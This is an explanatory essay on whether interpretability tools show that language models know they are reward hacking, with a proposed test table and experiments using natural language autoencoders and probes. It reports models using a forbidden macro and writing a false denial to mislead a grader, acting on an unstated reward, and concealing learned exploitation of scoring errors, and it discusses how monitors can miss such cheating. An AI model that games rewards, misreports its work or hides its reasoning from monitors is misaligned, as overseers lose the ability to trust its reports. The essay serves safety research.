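Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* makes a strong claim in its title. A direction that distinguishes cheating from honest work would be useful to a monitor, but would not by itself show that the model knows it is cheating. If a direction computed from simple pieces of code, some of which cheat, also identified agents that cheat on long tasks, that would suggest it doesn't depend on the wording of the original examples. But the direction might be detecting something else that cheating runs have in common, such as code that returns a fixed answer or a string of failed attempts before the cheat. As with jailbreaks, suitable comparison cases could tell these possibilities apart.

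| Case | Responds to shortcuts | Responds to repeated failure | Responds to breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution at the first attempt | low | low | low |
| Honest work after repeated failures | low | high | low |
| Shortcut that the user has allowed | high | low | low |
| Forbidden shortcut after repeated failures | high | high | high |

A direction suggests that the model represents its action as a violation only if it is high in the last row and in no other row. People or tests would have to supply the labels by establishing what the rules allowed and what the agent did. If the model "knows" that its action is a violation in a sense that affects its choice, changing the representation should change what it does.

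Natural language autoencoders have produced some evidence of each kind. During training, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used a macro in a task after being told not to, and added a line to its script stating that it had not used one. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the autoencoder's explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model never wrote that this was its purpose. This is consistent with the model knowing it was cheating, but it is one transcript, and claims about a model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about its prompt.

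In a simpler experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the explanations of its activations did. The researchers then edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. This increased odd answers more than adding a random vector did. The model was therefore using information about the reward that it had not stated. The experiment doesn't show that the model regarded an even answer as cheating.

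In another case, a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged returned 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote and had not planned to deceive. A probe could accurately detect deception at that token without showing why the model acted as it did.

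In one experiment, the researchers knew in advance what the model had learned. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training had taught it to exploit those biases and conceal this. An automated investigator succeeded if it discovered the model had learned that its odd habits exploited scoring errors. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder, and in less than 3% with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder can therefore help recover such knowledge, though it usually didn't, and earlier training had explicitly planted that knowledge.

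The compute required also limits the method's use as a monitor. The verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript. A probe for cheating takes far less compute, though most of its alarms could be false if cheating is rare. An investigator could use the verbalizer's explanations to form a hypothesis about a suspicious run, then build a probe to test it on other runs.

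Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that a model that goes beyond self-jailbreaking to sincerely rationalise harmful conduct may lack the inner conflict that some deception probes detect.
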